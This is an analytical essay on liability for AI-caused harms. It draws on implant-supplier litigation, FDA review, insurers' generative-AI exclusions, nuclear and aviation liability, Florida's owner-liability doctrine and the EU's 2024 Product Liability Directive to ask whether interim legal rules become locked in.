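Lawsuits involving AI are multiplying, but most concern losses other than bodily harm. The insurance broker Gallagher counted nearly eleven times as many in 2025 as in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent claims made up 11.9% and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, a label Gallagher used for privacy violations and misuse of data, not bodily harm. In October 2026 John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, still described "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. This fits the slow start to litigation that Graham described.

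### What lawsuits did to implant makers

Companies say that uncertain liability also costs the public, because fear of lawsuits stops firms from developing useful products. The best evidence for this comes from medical implants, in an earlier paper by Galasso and Luo (2019), *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, in 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 people. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant.

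DuPont stopped selling material for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo explain this with a model in which a supplier can raise its price to cover the expected legal cost of each unit. Once that cost exceeds what any customer would pay, the supplier does better to leave the market. These suppliers lost little by leaving because implants were a tiny part of their business, but implant makers often had no other source.

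Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have put inventors off for other reasons. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms also cut back on implant patenting relative to foreign firms, which could buy more easily from suppliers abroad, so a general fall in demand for implants is unlikely to explain the drop.

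In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, unless the material itself was defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the act's effect, since implant makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered them better insurance. Common law already protected material suppliers, which is partly why DuPont kept winning in court. The act added a quick way out of a lawsuit, before the legal bills grew. It did nothing for Vitek's patients, who were left with a bankrupt manufacturer and a supplier that did not have to pay.

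Parts of the AI industry have a similar structure, with a few large developers supplying models to many small companies that could not survive a serious judgment. Galasso and Luo think the same problem could arise there. But a model developer earns much of its income from these customers, so it would lose a lot by abandoning them. It can also monitor how people use its model and change how the model behaves, whereas DuPont could do nothing about a polymer it had already sold. A company that sells only chips or computing power is closer to DuPont's position. The study therefore gives some support for protecting those suppliers and much less for exempting model developers.

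Lawsuits against the maker of the product itself seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the affected category to the FDA. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, submissions recovered soon after litigation ended, and patenting never fell. Devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

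One possible reason for the delay is that plaintiffs may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. This effect may be weaker for software, because an AI company that updates its model every few weeks could hardly stop doing so for seven years. But the firms in the sample were large and established, and a start-up might not survive long enough to recover.

### The cost of going first

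Ariel Stern, a Harvard economist, measured another burden on innovators, longer regulatory review, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). Over three decades of FDA approvals, the first high-risk device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the second. She estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total spent on bringing a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the first to market with a new kind of device.

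The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models in new product categories. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, notes that the first device in a new category still took longer to approve, although reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked, so unfamiliar technology did not explain the delay. Approval became faster once the agency published objective guidelines for a type of device.

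Stern studied approval, not liability, and most AI products need no approval before sale. Her results show only that unclear criteria can be costly for the first firm to face them. If liability works the same way, a regulator could help early AI companies by publishing what counts as adequate testing, without taking away anyone's right to sue. Nobody has tested this for AI, but Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* offers some indirect support. When the FDA relaxed its controls on certain devices, innovation increased and severe adverse events did not. These events declined where firms faced greater liability, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits partly replaced the FDA's controls.

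### Insurers write AI out

Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* why insurers now want to change this. A single faulty vision system on a production line can pass an entire run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little data on past losses to use in setting premiums.

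The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The second removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to claims over finished products and completed work.

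The phrase "arising out of" could be read broadly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. The ISO's definition of generative AI is also loose. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", so an insurer might argue that a vision system's assessment of a machine part is a response. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, but no leading case had tested these exclusions by July 2026.

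Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions with state regulators by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. The count does not show how many policies contain the exclusions, and a drafter of the ISO wording said that month that he did not know how many insurers were using it. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

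Marsh's executives object that AI is becoming part of so many ordinary processes that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in broad cover, but the contractor's estimate illustrates the problem well. The ISO's side replies that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all. Some older policies may still pay. For example, Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance might cover a business interrupted by an AI failure.

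Other insurers are selling AI cover separately. Testudo's policy covers bodily injury from relying on AI output, but it does not yet insure companies that develop or sell AI. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). Some British insurers have instead added AI to existing policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). CFC did so for intellectual property cover in September, after Beazley made a similar change (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

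Businesses do not have to buy any of these policies. A business that overlooks a new exclusion when it renews its insurance may have no cover for AI, and a person it injures could win a judgment that it cannot pay.

### Would strict liability make victims pay twice?

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI, because victims would not have to prove a defect in an opaque system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave victims worse off. His view may influence judges, because he is drafting the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI.

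Suppose an AI product injures someone who needs $40,000 of treatment, and the person's health insurer pays. If the seller is strictly liable, its liability insurer also pays for the injury, and the seller raises its prices to cover the premiums. Consumers then pay for two policies that cover the same loss. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may prevent some injuries, but thinks potential victims lose overall unless this benefit exceeds the extra cost of insurance.

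American health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from the victim's damages, which removes some of the duplication. The best reply, though, is that people's own insurance leaves many losses uncovered. Health insurance doesn't replace lost earnings, compensate a bereaved family or pay someone defamed by a chatbot. The argument also fits bystanders poorly. The injured bus passengers in Tallinn could not have paid for Starship's liability insurance through its prices unless they also used its deliveries.

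Health insurance also gives an AI company no reason to be careful. Lior thinks liability insurers can give companies some incentive by rewarding cautious customers, but not if they exclude AI from coverage. Geistfeld's argument is therefore persuasive for modest physical injuries to customers with good insurance, and much less so for deaths, financial losses and harm to strangers.

### Promises to pay

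Some companies have accepted liability without waiting for a court to impose it. In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then chief executive of Volvo Cars, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Ten years later Volvo still did not sell the public a car that could drive without supervision, so the pledge had protected hardly anyone.

Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and lets drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses caused by its automated parking in China, so that owners need not claim on their own insurance. Both promises apply to low speeds or limited conditions, where serious crashes are less likely. Neither would have helped the couple a Tesla hit in Key Largo, because Autopilot only assisted the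 driver.

The indemnities that AI companies offer their customers mostly cover copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment, provided the customers had used its built-in filters. Google and OpenAI made similar offers within two months. AI developers offer indemnities to win buyers who were worried about copyright, whereas the remaining suppliers in the implant trade demanded indemnities from their customers.

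These indemnities do not cover most of the people in the AI lawsuits so far. A company that uses a chatbot could ask the developer to cover its losses if a photographer sued it for copying, but usually not if a customer sued after following the chatbot's dangerous advice or a job applicant alleged discrimination. Consumers get much less protection than business customers. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for individual users limited its liability to $100 or the fees paid in the past year, whichever was greater, although courts do not always enforce such limits when someone has been physically injured.

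## Do interim rules lock in outcomes?

Limits on liability such as the $100 cap in OpenAI's consumer terms may last a few years or several generations. Florida still holds car owners liable under a 1920 court ruling, and Congress has extended a nuclear liability law, passed in 1957 for ten years, until 2065. But most American states have dropped an early rule that made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. A rule that lasts isn't necessarily locked in, because it may have lasted on its merits. The best candidate for lock-in among the rules for driving, trading and medical devices is the FDA's 510(k) route, which the agency kept after the reviewers it had appointed advised replacing it.

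### How a rule becomes hard to change

Courts follow earlier decisions, so the order in which cases arrive can affect the law for a long time. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* explains this with ideas from economics, biology and rational choice theory. The economic idea is that each decision following a rule makes the next more likely to follow it. Judge Conway relied on a ruling about Lyft's app when she treated Character.AI as a product, and another judge can now cite both.

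In the biological account, law may stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly, but judges make the new rule out of the old one. Florida's judges, for example, added cars in 1920 to a list of dangerous things that had begun with fire, floods and poisons. In the rational choice account, courts consider options one after another, and an early choice can rule out later options. Once the judges in Hangzhou had classed an AI app as a service, for example, the user had to prove fault and could not simply argue that the app was a defective product.

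Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where being stuck with an old rule is likely to do serious harm. For AI, this advice will matter mainly once appeals courts start to rule, because most decisions so far do not bind other courts.

A rule is also harder to change if other rules depend on it. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls such a rule "embedded". German keeper liability is deeply embedded, since compulsory insurance and the victim's direct claim against the insurer both require a keeper. No comparable rules depend on a one-off test permit.

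Companies and insurers also plan on the assumption that a rule will last. Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the example of American software, which developers sell "as is" under contracts that disclaim liability. Courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical products decades ago but have mostly accepted them for software, although no statute protects software in general. Ball thinks that full liability could end two decades of software-driven growth. Even critics of the current arrangement have to consider how changing it would disrupt businesses that rely on it. The arrangement has nonetheless begun to weaken. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents whose sons died in a crash sue Snap over a feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling.

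Finally, people who gain from a rule will defend it. Trial lawyers, for example, opposed federal bills that might have blocked injury suits over automated cars. People who would gain from a change are often harder to organise, since few of them know in advance that they will be injured.

### The theory that litigation improves the law

Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued in 1977 that bad rules tend to disappear because people keep going to court over them. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) reviews both arguments and the criticism that followed.

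Suppose a rule costs railways $10 million a year in precautions and saves neighbouring farmers only $6 million. If a railway settles one farmer's claim, the rule stays in force and the railway will lose money on the next claim too. It therefore has a strong reason to fight, and more to gain from winning than the farmers have to lose. An efficient rule would not create this gap, so the parties would be more likely to settle. Wasteful rules therefore reach judges more often and have more chances to be overturned, even if the judges are not trying to find the efficient rule. Priest makes a simpler argument that wasteful rules raise the stakes in a dispute, and people litigate more when more is at stake.

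Rubin's version works only if both sides expect to have the same dispute again. That is plausible for railways and farmers but not for a family suing OpenAI over a chatbot, because the company will face the same legal question many times and the family does not expect to face it again. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1982 that the law may then come to favour whichever side can organise and pay for litigation more easily, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. A company in OpenAI's position can also settle the cases it expects to lose, so that only the cases it expects to win produce precedents.

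William Landes and Richard Posner raised the further problem that a failed challenge can strengthen a bad precedent. By 1998 Rubin accepted that these models had not shown the law to be efficient. The legal scholar Zywicki adds that the models address litigants' demand for new rules but neglect the conditions under which courts supply them.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) offers a more hopeful theory that doesn't depend on litigants choosing the right cases. It assumes judges are biased, some towards victims and some towards defendants. Changing the law takes effort, so a judge who only mildly dislikes a rule will leave it alone. A judge who does act cannot overrule the precedent but can "distinguish" it by keeping the old rule and making the result depend on an additional fact.

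In their example, a dog bites a man and a court must decide whether the owner should have kept it on a leash. The dog's aggressiveness, *a*, and the crowdedness of the place, *d*, each range from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally likely. A leash is worth using when *a* + *d* is at least 1, so an ideal court would hold the owner liable in exactly those cases.

Suppose the first case is only about aggressiveness, and the judge makes owners liable when *a* is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. For example, the owner of a calm dog (*a* = 0.4) running loose in a playground (*d* = 0.9) isn't liable but should be. A later judge can also consider crowdedness. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best revised rule makes owners of calm dogs liable when *d* is at least 3/4 and owners of aggressive dogs liable when *d* is at least 1/4. The revised rule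 gives the wrong answer in an eighth of cases.

A judge biased towards owners could instead set both crowdedness thresholds at 1, which would excuse almost everyone and be wrong half the time. Gennaioli and Shleifer show that opposite biases cancel out on average, while the benefit of considering an extra fact remains. They call this the Cardozo Theorem because Cardozo, who decided *MacPherson v. Buick*, had written that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

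The theorem is about the average of many possible histories, but each state has only one. In the model, the revised rule is permanent because no further facts remain to be added, so a state that is unlucky in its second judge is stuck with a bad rule. Real courts can usually find another fact or overrule a precedent, but they need a case in which to do it, and confidential settlements reduce the number of cases that reach a ruling.

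### One rule in 461 building disputes

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether American courts converge on a single rule. Two of the three had already published more optimistic theories. Posner suggested in 1973 that judge-made law tends towards efficiency, and Shleifer co-wrote the dog-bite model.

"The Evolution of a Legal Rule" examines the economic loss rule, which stops people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. If a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in, the owner must rely on the contract to recover the cost of fixing the windows. If the rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue for negligence. The paper covers all 461 state appeals decisions its search found that applied the rule to construction between 1970 and 2005. Construction changed little over the period and is similar across the country, so the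 states had no obvious need for different rules.

Courts applied the rule without exception in about 63% of the cases. They used an exception that most states accept, such as fraud, in another 25%, and one that courts elsewhere had rejected in the remaining 12%. Exceptions became less common for about 20 years and then more common again. Niblett and colleagues note that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

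The states also differed widely. Courts in New York made exceptions in 16% of cases and courts in California in 53%. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more frequent in Florida. Neither economic growth, nor the way states choose judges, nor the judges' politics explained the differences.

These results count against the theory that litigation leads to the best rule. They also count against a simple theory of lock-in, because courts kept changing a rule that had looked settled. The study also bears on Graham's hypothesis that untypical early cases leave persistent rules. Early rulings were unusual, but courts relied less on unusual exceptions as they gained experience. In states with more than ten decisions, courts used these exceptions significantly more often in the first ten than in later ones. The study covers disputes between builders and owners, who can protect themselves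 by contract, so it may be a poor guide to injuries from a new technology.

### Florida's car owners

In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court held a company liable after an employee took its car on a personal errand and negligently injured someone. An employer isn't normally liable for what staff do on their own time, but the company was liable as the car's owner because the court classed the car as a "dangerous instrumentality". An owner who lets another person drive a dangerous instrumentality must pay for the driver's negligence, however careful the owner has been.

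The 1920 court worried that victims would usually get nothing if only the driver was liable. Drivers did not have to carry liability insurance then, and Florida passed its first law on the subject in 1947, according to Justice Couriel's opinion in *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023). Other states did not copy the ruling. *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a law review note, found that only Florida's courts had applied such a theory to cars, and Couriel found the same in 2023. Owner liability itself is less unusual, since New York and California also make owners liable for drivers they have permitted to use the car, but they do so by statute.

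Florida's courts meanwhile extended the doctrine to borrowed and rented cars, and later to golf carts. In 2018 they applied it to a construction loader whose operator had dropped a tree stump on a contractor's hand, so the company that leased out the machine had to pay. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (2019), a staff analysis of a bill, an appeals court had acknowledged that the doctrine creates "real and perceived inequities".

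Legislators narrowed Florida's owner-liability rule in stages. In 1986 they exempted companies that lease out cars for a year or more, and in 1999 they capped what short-term rental companies and private owners could owe. Congress barred such claims against car rental companies in 2005. Florida's 2019 bill exempted companies that lease out construction equipment, provided the customer has insurance. One of its sponsors was Tom Leek, who seven years later introduced the bill to protect makers of driving systems.

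The caps matter a great deal in a serious crash. In 2015 Kyle Lambert, aged 21, hit the motorcyclist Bruce Emerson in a family car and left him quadriplegic. A jury assessed the damages at $27.4 million, which deductions reduced to $18.9 million. Kyle's father owned the car and owed $600,000, the legal maximum. The trial judge also made Kyle's mother liable for the full $18.9 million, because she was the car's main user and had lent it to him that evening. An appeals court reversed this in 2020, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2023, reasoning that such claims would let victims get around the cap whenever a family shared a car. Couriel added that the court was declining to expand the doctrine, not abolishing it, and that a statute changes judge-made law only if it does so clearly.

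Lock-in explains only part of this history. The original reason for the doctrine still had some force, because as late as 2025 Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. The pattern of exemptions fits the theory about organised groups better than lock-in does. Leasing and rental companies were almost completely exempted, while private owners, who have no comparable lobby, got only a cap on their liability.

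### A ten-year law that will last 108 years

In 1957 private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for at most $60 million, and an official study had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies would not build reactors on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act provided up to $500 million in additional government coverage and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million. Congress meant the act to last ten years and expected insurers to know enough by then to offer more coverage.

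Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1965, 1975, 1988 and 2005, and in March 2024 extended it by 40 years to the end of 2065. Congress also changed the law substantially. Amendments in 1966 made operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, making their liability close to strict. From 1975 Congress replaced the government's share of compensation with payments from the industry. Each operator now buys $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

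The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability has survived every renewal. If an accident cost more than the cap, victims would depend on Congress, which the act commits only to considering further help. The shortage of private insurance that led to the cap also remains. The $60 million of private cover available for a reactor in 1957 would be more than $650 million in today's money, and cover has since shrunk in real terms. The act may have contributed to this, since companies that owe nothing above a cap have no reason to buy insurance beyond it.

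Expiry dates put little pressure on Congress to end the scheme. When the Price-Anderson Act lapsed in 1987 and again in 2002, reactors that already had a licence kept their protection, and only new reactors would have lacked it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also recommended renewal in 1998 and 2021. The temporary rule became permanent through repeated decisions, in a debate where the industry had invested heavily and any future victims were unknown.

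Some writers on AI support the act. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and should have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap need not make developers careless if it is well above what they could pay, because bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and advise operators on safety, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also draws on nuclear liability, but questions whether public money should back a private technology that may not clearly provide a public good.

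### Damage from falling aircraft

Early aviation law made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, because flying was dangerous and people on the ground could do nothing to prevent a crash. About twenty states adopted this rule from a model law of 1922, the Uniform Aeronautics Act. The argument for strict liability weakened as flying became safer and more common. The model law's drafters withdrew it in 1943, and most of those states later moved to negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability when a plane crashed onto a man's property in Seattle, even though the *Restatement* had recommended it ten years earlier.

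Britain adopted a similar rule in 1920 and still has it. The British statute also stopped landowners from suing over ordinary flights above their land, which gave aircraft operators a reason to accept the statute as a whole. In the United States, the main beneficiaries of strict liability were the few people whom a plane might hit, and they had no organisation to defend it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Britain's single national legislature may also have made a difference.

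Other early rules have also been replaced. Gifford describes how negligence replaced an older strict liability during industrialisation, and how workers' compensation then replaced negligence in factories. Under workers' compensation, injured employees receive limited payments without proving fault.

### Driving, trading and devices compared

| Field | Interim rule | In force | Fate | Main defenders |
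|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Keeper liability (Germany) | Since 1909 | Retained, with higher caps | Government and parliament |
| Driving | Operator liability (Japan) | Since 1955 | Retained | Official expert groups |
| Driving | Test driver responsible (UK) | Since 2015 | Displaced for authorised cars | No clear defender |
| Driving | State injury suits (US) | Throughout | Still in force, no federal statute | Trial lawyers, consumer groups |
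| Trading | 60% threshold for cancelling trades (US) | May 2010 | Replaced in September 2010 | No clear defender |
| Trading | Price bands (US) | Pilot, 2012–2019 | Made permanent, with changes | SEC and exchanges |
| Trading | Licence for high-frequency traders (Germany) | Since 2013 | Retained under EU directive | German legislators |
| Devices | Some devices classed as drugs (US) | Until 1976 | Codified as strictest class | FDA |
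| Devices | State injury suits (US) | Throughout | Displaced for most claims over fully approved devices | Patients, some members of Congress |
| Devices | 510(k) clearance (US) | Since 1976 | Retained | FDA and manufacturers |

The last row differs from the others because 510(k) is part of the dedicated statute. The comparison includes 510(k) because Congress created it to ease the transition from the old rules, and it became the normal route to market.

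Of the ten rules, most with an organised defender survived, and the two with no clear defender did not. Ten rules are too few to establish a pattern. They are also well known, and rules that vanished quietly are less likely to appear in any history, so the list overstates how often interim rules last. A rule may have gained a defender because of its merits, in which case the defender may not be a separate cause of its survival. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a rule. The closest substitute is to compare places, such as Britain and the United States on liability for falling aircraft, but those places differ in other ways too.

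Several of the interim rules that survived had passed a review. Two Japanese expert groups examined operator liability six years apart, and both kept it because it compensates victims quickly. The SEC made the price bands permanent only after the exchanges fixed problems that appeared during the pilot. Both cases can be explained without lock-in, although reviewers can be too lenient toward a familiar rule.

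The FDA, by contrast, kept the 510(k) process against the advice of the Institute of Medicine. The staff time and delays that change would have involved were a serious obstacle. By the figures the Supreme Court cited in 1996, a full approval took FDA staff about 1,180 hours longer than a 510(k) review. The agency clears roughly 3,000 devices a year, so giving them all a full review would take some 3.5 million extra hours a year, or the work of nearly 2,000 people. The Institute did not propose full review for every device, but any stricter system would have needed more staff and delayed products whose makers had planned for a quick review.

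The FDA may also have been right on the merits, since the Institute did not find that cleared devices were generally dangerous. But the agency was judging a process that would have been expensive for it to replace. AI developers now have a stake in that judgment too, because nearly all authorised AI devices reached the market through 510(k).

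## Have interim rules shaped the AI liability laws written so far?

Legislators can preserve an interim rule by writing it into the later statute. The EU did this in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, whose drafters recorded that they were codifying court rulings. Those rulings concerned pacemakers, a vaccine and a newspaper column, not AI. American legislators have mostly reacted to publicised deaths and hacking, or worked from model bills. Some of their texts resemble court rulings on AI, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the rulings influenced them.

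| Law or proposal | Earlier rule | Link |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive: proof of defect and cause | EU rulings on medical products | Documented |
| EU directive: information is not a product | *KRONE* (2021) | Documented, indirectly |
| EU directive: software is a product | No EU ruling | Absent |
| California AB 316 and Utah's 2024 act | *Moffatt* (2024) | Similar only |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Negligence | Similar only |
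| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | *Garcia* (2025) | Documented for the death, similar only for the ruling |
| New Jersey A5607 | *Garcia* (2025) | Similar only; the documented source is a model bill |
| Senators' proposals, autumn 2026 | None | Absent from their stated reasons |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Rulings that leave responsibility with the doctor | Similar only |

The grades for the American laws are based on their texts and their sponsors' public reasons. State legislatures seldom publish anything as detailed as the European Commission's impact assessments, so interim rules could have influenced American laws in ways that are harder to trace.

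### A pacemaker ruling becomes a general rule

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, left courts to work out what counted as a product and how a victim could prove a defect. The European Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022, and its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) gave "codifying PLD-related case law" as one of the aims (PLD is the 1985 directive). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), repeats this aim in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides courts in interpreting EU law but does not bind them as the articles do.

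The most influential of these rulings concerned two German patients who received pacemakers around 2000. Five years later, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the manufacturer issued an urgent warning about the model, and a dispute followed over whether it had to reimburse health insurers for replacing the devices. Nobody had shown that these particular pacemakers were faulty, but in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that this did not matter. The law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes the court's reasoning that patients can expect especially high safety from such devices, and that the problem lay in their "abnormal potential for damage". Under the ruling, if a group or production series has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in it as defective.

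The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) summarised the ruling as covering a pacemaker from the same production series as one "already proven to be defective", and Recital 30 of the directive uses the same phrase. But the judges had required only a potential defect in the series, not proof that any single device was faulty, and they had also mentioned products of the same "group". The recital is therefore narrower than the ruling. Courts can probably still apply the broader version, since the directive's basic test, the safety that people are entitled to expect, has barely changed.

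The difference could matter for medical software. Suppose a program that reads scans misses three times as many tumours as comparable programs. Under the 2015 reasoning, a patient could argue that this error rate makes every copy defective. On a strict reading of the recital, someone would first have to prove that one copy was defective. That should be easier for software than for pacemakers because the copies are identical. However, a developer that changes its model every few weeks could argue that each version is a separate series. The recital also bases the rule on the high expectations people have of products such as life-sustaining devices, so the rule may not help someone harmed by a general chatbot.

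### The horseradish column

In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper published a column on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. It told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and the paper only carried it, so strict liability did not apply. The reader could still try to prove fault under national law.

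The Commission's impact assessment cites *KRONE* for the point that product liability does not cover service providers. Recital 13 of the directive then goes a little further by excluding information as such, including the content of e-books and media files. In a case note on the ruling, *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, Mantrov (2023) expected the 2022 proposal to produce the same result for the horseradish column whether the newspaper was printed or electronic. The publisher would be liable under product rules only for a physical fault, such as ink that caused a rash.

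Recital 13 also treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, but it does not specify whether this rule or the exclusion for information applies to what a chatbot writes. If a chatbot recommended applying horseradish for three hours, its developer would argue that the answer was information, like the column. The injured user would argue that the software was unsafe because it generated dangerous advice.

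The user has the better argument. In *KRONE*, the publisher had printed an outside expert's words, and the mistake was unrelated to the properties of newspapers. A chatbot's answer comes from the software itself, and under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour". The developer can reasonably reply that almost all of a chatbot's output is information, so the exclusion would mean little if it did not apply to chatbots.

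Judge Conway made a similar distinction in Florida when she let Megan Garcia's claims over the design of Character.AI proceed but not claims over the ideas in its conversations. The EU had already settled its text, so it could not have borrowed the distinction from her. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic had long been reluctant to treat words as products, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

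### Why the EU did not wait for a ruling on software

There was almost no interim rule to codify on whether software is a product. An evaluation covering 2000 to 2016 found 798 court cases under the 1985 directive, and a study done for the evaluation identified only one claim for harm caused by software. The directive defined products as "movables". Austria and Belgium took this to mean tangible things, while Estonia's law already covered software. Companies also disagreed, and some argued that only software installed before a product was sold counted.

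Most industry respondents wanted the European Commission to clear this up with non-binding guidance. The Commission rejected the idea because its expert group could not agree on what the 1985 text meant. Guidance would have needed broad agreement, so it could have confirmed only the narrowest reading, that manufacturers are liable for software they install before sale. According to the impact assessment, a court might eventually have resolved the rest if someone had referred a suitable case. That could have taken a long time, since there had been only one software claim in nearly two decades.

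The new directive covers software however a company supplies it, including over the internet. Software companies had objected that they cannot control how customers use their programs. The Commission replied that the same is true of any component. Manufacturers of physical products had complained that they were strictly liable for faults in other companies' code, and that software suppliers' contracts often stopped them from recovering the money. Carmakers' suppliers pointed out that a self-driving car may depend on continuous location data from another company. Automated driving therefore entered the Commission's reasoning through an industry example rather than a crash such as the one in Tempe.

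Under the directive, a company that supplies an AI model to an app developer can now be liable as the maker of a defective component. Garcia made this kind of claim against Google. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such a model into its product is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the model are not.

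The directive also removes a defence that might have helped Starship after the Tallinn collision, namely that it had never put its robots on the market. A manufacturer now includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and using it commercially for the first time has the same effect as selling it. This too has a medical precedent, which the Commission's impact assessment cites. In 2001 the Court of Justice treated a fluid used to prepare a kidney for transplant as a defective product, although patients received it as part of a medical service.

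### How the directive helps victims prove a case

Under the 1985 directive, 53% of rejected claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect or its link to the harm. The EU court had allowed national courts to help claimants with this proof. In 2014 it accepted national rules that gave victims access to a manufacturer's information. In 2017 it considered the case of a man with no family history of multiple sclerosis who developed the disease shortly after a vaccination. It held that national courts could infer a causal link without conclusive scientific evidence if the other evidence was strong enough. The impact assessment discusses both rulings and the pacemaker case as background to its proposals, so the link between these cases and the proposals is fully documented.

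These rulings only permitted countries to help claimants. The directive requires them to, because practice varied between countries. A Swedish court could order a company to produce any document, while in Germany or Poland the claimant had to name the specific document, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's files.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume this if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

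The patient may still be unable to explain what the software did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect was likely, or that the defect probably caused the overdose. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI works to prove this difficulty. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

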